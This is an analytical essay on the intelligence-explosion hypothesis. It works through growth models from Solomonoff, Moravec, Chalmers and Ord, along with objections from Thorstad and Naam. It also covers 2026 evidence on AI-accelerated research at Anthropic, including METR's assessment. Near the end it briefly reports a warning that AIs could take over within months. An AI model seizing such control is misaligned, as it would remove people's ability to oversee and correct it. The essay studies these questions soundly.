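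Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, published an early model of this kind in 1985. He supposed that AI would take over making computers faster, so that each doubling of speed would halve the wait for the next. The waits add up to four years, the same total that Yudkowsky used in 1996.

According to Ord, Moravec later noticed that speed doesn't need to double each time. Suppose that the first generation of machines takes two years to design the second. If the $n$th generation is $n$ times as fast as the first, the waits are 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2 years, and so on. Their total grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite. But if the $n$th generation is $n^2$ times as fast, the waits are 2, 1/2, 2/9 and 1/8 years, and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years.

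The philosopher David Chalmers tried to make the argument without assuming anything about computer speed. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he argues that people will build a machine of human-level intelligence by a method they can improve, and will therefore build a slightly better one. That machine will be slightly better at designing machines, and so on, until the machines are as far above people as people are above mice. The last stage relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which the forum post *Why AI may not foom* quotes as the claim that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate" increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

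The argument depends on the word "proportionate". If a machine that is 10 per cent better can always design a successor that is another 10 per cent better, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as able as the original. If each gain is only half the previous one, there is no explosion, as in the earlier example of machines that never reach an ability of 3. Chalmers thought that the gains might even grow. He argued that the difference between Turing and an average person was small in absolute terms, but that Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This is a good reason to think that small differences in intelligence can matter a lot among people, but one example doesn't show that the same holds for every later generation of machines.

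In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky similarly identifies the key question about Good's thesis as the return on putting intelligence back into making more intelligence.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough evidence for the growth they assume. He thinks the claim that machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong support. He then gives several reasons to expect the growth to slow.

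One is that good ideas become harder to find. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate, companies came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This sounds like a serious problem for Solomonoff's model. But over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold. If $\lambda = 1$, Jones's equation gives

$$\beta = \frac{\log 18}{\log 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.21$$

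and so $p$ is about 1.8. If every improvement in chips had produced a proportional increase in machine researchers, the research force would have grown far faster than the problems got harder. So this example actually supports an explosion, provided that researchers are all that progress requires. They weren't, since each generation of chips also needed more expensive factories.

The figures for AI software are closer to the borderline. Cunningham and colleagues take one estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and assume that research effort, including experiments, also triples. This makes $\lambda$ and $\beta$ equal, so $p$ would be almost exactly 1 if AI could supply all of that effort. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put $p$ above 1. But thinking more efficiently doesn't give AI more computers for experiments, so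 the true value of $p$ is probably lower than in either calculation.

Another of Thorstad's objections, and probably his strongest, is that research has bottlenecks. If one stage of research can't go any faster, it will eventually take up nearly all the time as the others speed up. The usual reply is that software needs no new factories, and that clever researchers can often learn as much from smaller experiments. How often they can is an empirical question, and most of the relevant data belongs to AI companies.

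Thorstad also points out that computing power has to grow exponentially to produce steady gains in chess and weather forecasting. The chess example depends on how improvement is measured. As Ord explains, chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, so we can't tell from ratings alone whether the returns are diminishing.

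His remaining objection is that physics limits how small and fast components can get. Progress must eventually reach that limit, but it might be slightly above the human level or enormously above it. Ord lists several lower ceilings that machines could reach first, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data.

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC tests, made a more basic objection in 2017. He argued that intelligence only exists in relation to a particular environment, so there is no general ability for a machine to increase. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that real environments have a lot in common. The human brain did not evolve for the Moon, but astronauts could still think there. The reply seems right about general intelligence, but it doesn't show how large $p$ is.

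### The time that each round takes

In the simple growth model, every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Ord's main contribution is to ask what changes when each round takes time. A company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help build its successor. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time.

Take the earlier example with $p = 1.5$, but let the improvements arrive once a year:

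$$S_{n+1} = S_n + 0.1\,S_n^{1.5}$$

Ability is now 53 after 20 years and about 5,900 after 25, instead of becoming infinite at 20. It still grows faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true however large $p$ is. Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time, as in Moravec's second series.

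Ord thinks this is very unlikely in practice. Developers can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but these changes soon stop helping if the model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up while AI takes over more of the research, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

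This makes a literal singularity less likely, but progress could still be fast enough to cause concern. If AI made research ten times faster and the effect never grew, companies would make a decade of ordinary progress every year.

Ord also shows that measuring $p$ for a while can't settle whether an explosion is coming, because the relationship may change later. Such measurements are still evidence, and so is any sign that $p$ is rising or that generation times are falling.

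### What Anthropic reported about itself

By 2026 people usually called Good's idea "recursive self-improvement". In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of the nine economists point out that writers use this term for anything from AI helping slightly with AI research to AI doing all of it. Much of the excitement followed Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Its most striking figure, as given in *RSI Is the New AGI*, is that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, compared with less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its programming tool. Each engineer was also merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and some of those lines may be ones that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

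Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic supplied the data, defined "led" and used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. The rise is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but outsiders can learn little from the exact percentage.

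In the same month, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Both reports could be true, because AI might lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace if that quarter was easier than the rest, or if people spent the time they saved waiting for experiments.

METR ran a small outside test with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of the time went on ideas that failed. METR considers the cost estimate very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The models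 started from code that people had already optimised heavily, which made improvements hard to find.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per index point} \times \text{points gained from efficiency}$$

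Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The first number is the figure of about 1 that they derive from the growth of efficiency and research effort. The third is about 6.5, which means that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. One more index point would therefore have to make AI research at least $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent, more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the economists estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The product is then

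$$1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5 \approx 0.6$$

Each improvement leads to another that is about 0.6 times as large, so the effect dies away. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger. The METR note calls its calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 9 per cent figure is the weakest part because it comes mostly from what engineers say about themselves. For a better estimate, the economists would need data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, but none is public. The economists don't work for the AI companies, though METR employs two of them and helped fund the work.

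Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates from published data that the feedback would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Both calculations are careful and use mostly public data, but they differ so much that we can't use either to determine how far away the threshold is. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

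His other arguments don't depend on that number. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises them. Two are that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. Naam adds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents at once solves problems faster but helps much less with harder problems. If he is right, $\lambda$ is low, and a company that can run a million AI researchers may get little more from them than from a few hundred. His evidence comes from few experiments, most of which used far fewer than a million agents.

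The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI suddenly became good at, because both reward enormous persistence in trying things that people haven't got round to. The comparison works well for small experiments, but testing a new way of training a very large model takes far more resources than checking a proof.

Hinton, Bengio and other researchers looked further ahead in a September paper. Exame (2026), in *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, reports that tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Neither Hinton nor Bengio works for a big AI company, but both had already signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Such an extrapolation also assumes the trend will continue, so it can't show whether feedback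 is about to change the trend.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staff, computing power and unreleased models.

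METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate depends on which models and methods the analysis includes:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
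| Anthropic's report on its Opus 5.5 model, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The Opus figure comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The newest models make a real difference here, and Naam may have found no acceleration because he couldn't have seen them in September. The 1.4 is harder to explain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

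METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On the central estimate, that means AI alone makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. If the employees' figure is even roughly right, most of the time they save doesn't speed up the company's progress, as would happen if there were a bottleneck.

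METR nevertheless saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind several times during the work. The test results may also overstate the improvement, because the tests cover tasks whose answers are easy to check.

METR says on its website that it accepts no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR (2026) has also criticised Anthropic, finding in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works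 at METR, thought after reading the November assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The main weakness is that outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic invited METR in but had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that Anthropic will soon publish its own analysis. Both reasons for the removals are believable, but readers must rely on METR's judgement of data from a single company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

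El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that every experiment in self-improvement had levelled off after one or two rounds, and that people had invented every major new design. The second point still seems largely true at Anthropic. McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people. But Good's argument allows for machines helping people before they can work alone, and a twofold speed-up is more than many specialists expected. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

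Some forecasters reacted strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at less than 50%. METR's figures don't show whose forecast is better. Doubling the pace of research could be a one-off benefit from good assistants, with ideas then getting harder to find as usual, or it could be the start of a process in which each gain brings the next one sooner. In the simple model, the two cases still look much alike after ten years, and Anthropic has had only one year of faster progress.
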